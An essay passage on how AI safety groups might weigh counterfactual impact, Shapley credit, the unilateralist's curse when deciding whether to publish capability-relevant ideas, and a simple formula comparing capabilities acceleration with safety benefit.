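Shapley values always add up to the total value produced. *Shapley values an introductory example* shows this with three players who hold a hand of cards worth 300 points between them. Shapley values also give equal credit for equal contributions, and they don't depend on who actually came first. These properties make them attractive to a donor comparing ten groups' claims about the same policy. The essay *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls them the "indisputably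 correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate.

Critics dispute the use of Shapley values, at least for decisions. Suppose a donor with $5,000 can fund one of two projects. The first saves three lives, but somebody else is 99.9% certain to fund it anyway. The second saves one life and has no other donor. A naive Shapley calculation splits the three lives between two donors and credits each with 1.5, so the first project looks better. But the donor's money would save only 0.003 lives in expectation in the first project, against one life in the second. A safety group choosing its next project is in the same position, so it should use counterfactual effects, and keep Shapley values for sharing out credit or blame afterwards.

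Counterfactual effects can still mislead a whole movement, as with the safety researchers who each justified working on RLHF because somebody else would do it anyway. If there were five of them, all equally ready to do the work, Shapley values would give each a fifth of the blame for the acceleration. If they trust one another enough, a more direct solution is to decide together and estimate their effect as a group. Their counterfactual effect is then the whole acceleration, and they can ask whether the work justifies it.

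### Publishing when others have the same idea

Groups that can't decide together face another problem when each is free to publish. Suppose five groups have independently found a way to make agents more capable, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group judges this correctly 90% of the time. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. The group that publishes will usually be the one that most underestimated the harm. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse, and argued that people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests.

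Conjecture applied the same reasoning to safety groups that advance capabilities because they think it will help alignment. Any of them can do so without asking the others, so it will happen more often than it should.

If the five groups showed one another the idea and followed a majority vote, the chance of a harmful publication would fall from 41% to just under 1%, assuming they make their mistakes independently. Groups that share friends and funders, and have read the same essays, will often make the same mistake, and voting then helps much less.

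The curse works in the other direction when any one group can block publication. Suppose the paper is useful, each of the five again judges correctly 90% of the time, and all must agree before it comes out. There is then a 41% chance that at least one wrongly blocks it. Safety groups that send a paper to several worried colleagues, and withhold it if any object, will therefore publish too little even if each colleague is reasonable.

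A group also has to consider how much harm it prevents by holding back. If it can't reach the four other groups and each has a 10% chance of publishing, there is a 34% chance that at least one will publish anyway. Holding back then prevents at most about two thirds of the harm.

### Days lost and safety work gained

A timeline shift doesn't tell a group what to do until it is set against the good the work does. A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* proposed a simple way to compare them for the whole field. Let A be the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, and B the speed-up they cause as a share of what they would cause if they worked on capabilities directly. Let C be the harm of bringing capabilities forward by a month, divided by the benefit of bringing safety research forward by a month. The harm from capabilities externalities, as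 a fraction of the value of the safety work, is then

A × B × C.

The commenter guessed that A was between 1 and 10%, B about 10% and C about 10, which makes the harm between 1 and 10% of the benefit. C is greater than 1 because faster progress leaves less time for governments and the public to prepare, as well as for safety research. C should rise as governments and the public do more with that time, and the commenter thought it had been much less than 10 in the past. After allowing for progress that doesn't come from research, the commenter estimated the harm at about 1% of the benefit.

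Avoiding the harm also has a downside. The commenter guessed that a field that ruled out 30% of its possible topics would lose at least two to four times as much as one that did 30% less of everything, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics.

As in the share method, people disagree mainly about how much safety researchers speed up AI. The commenter thought most of the safety community would put B nearer to 100% than 10%. For "good alignment work", the commenter thought many would say 1,000%, meaning that such work speeds up capabilities ten times as much as working on them directly. The harm is worth considering when choosing a project if B is 100%, and is a main consideration if B is 1,000%.

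The 30 researchers can make the same comparison for themselves. They are 5% of the 600 technical safety researchers, so if they are about average, a year of their work brings safety research forward by 18 days. If m is 1, it also brings capabilities forward by 2.6 hours. With a C of 10, that is as bad as losing 1.1 days of safety research, or 6% of the benefit. If a company would have paid for half of their safety work anyway, the benefit falls to nine days and the harm is 12% of it, so the group should carry on in either case.

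If m is 30, capabilities arrive 3.3 days sooner. This is as bad as losing 33 days of safety research, which outweighs the 18 days gained. Christiano's conversion would halve the loss to about 16 days, and the group would roughly break even. A group that believes it has this much insight should choose its topics carefully, unless it is also much better than average at safety research.

For a single paper, let S be the number of days by which it brings safety research forward and L the expected number of days by which it brings capabilities forward. The group should publish if

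S > C × L.

The idea for making agents notice their own mistakes had an L of 1.8 days, so it would have to save the safety field more than 18 days, which is about as much as the whole group achieves in a year and more than most papers save. The group would do better to show the idea to a few people who can use it for safety, and reconsider once another group publishes something similar. A routine paper on monitoring might have an L of ten minutes, so it would need to save the field only an hour and 40 minutes.

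If S is close to zero, even ten minutes is too much, but such a paper isn't worth writing anyway.
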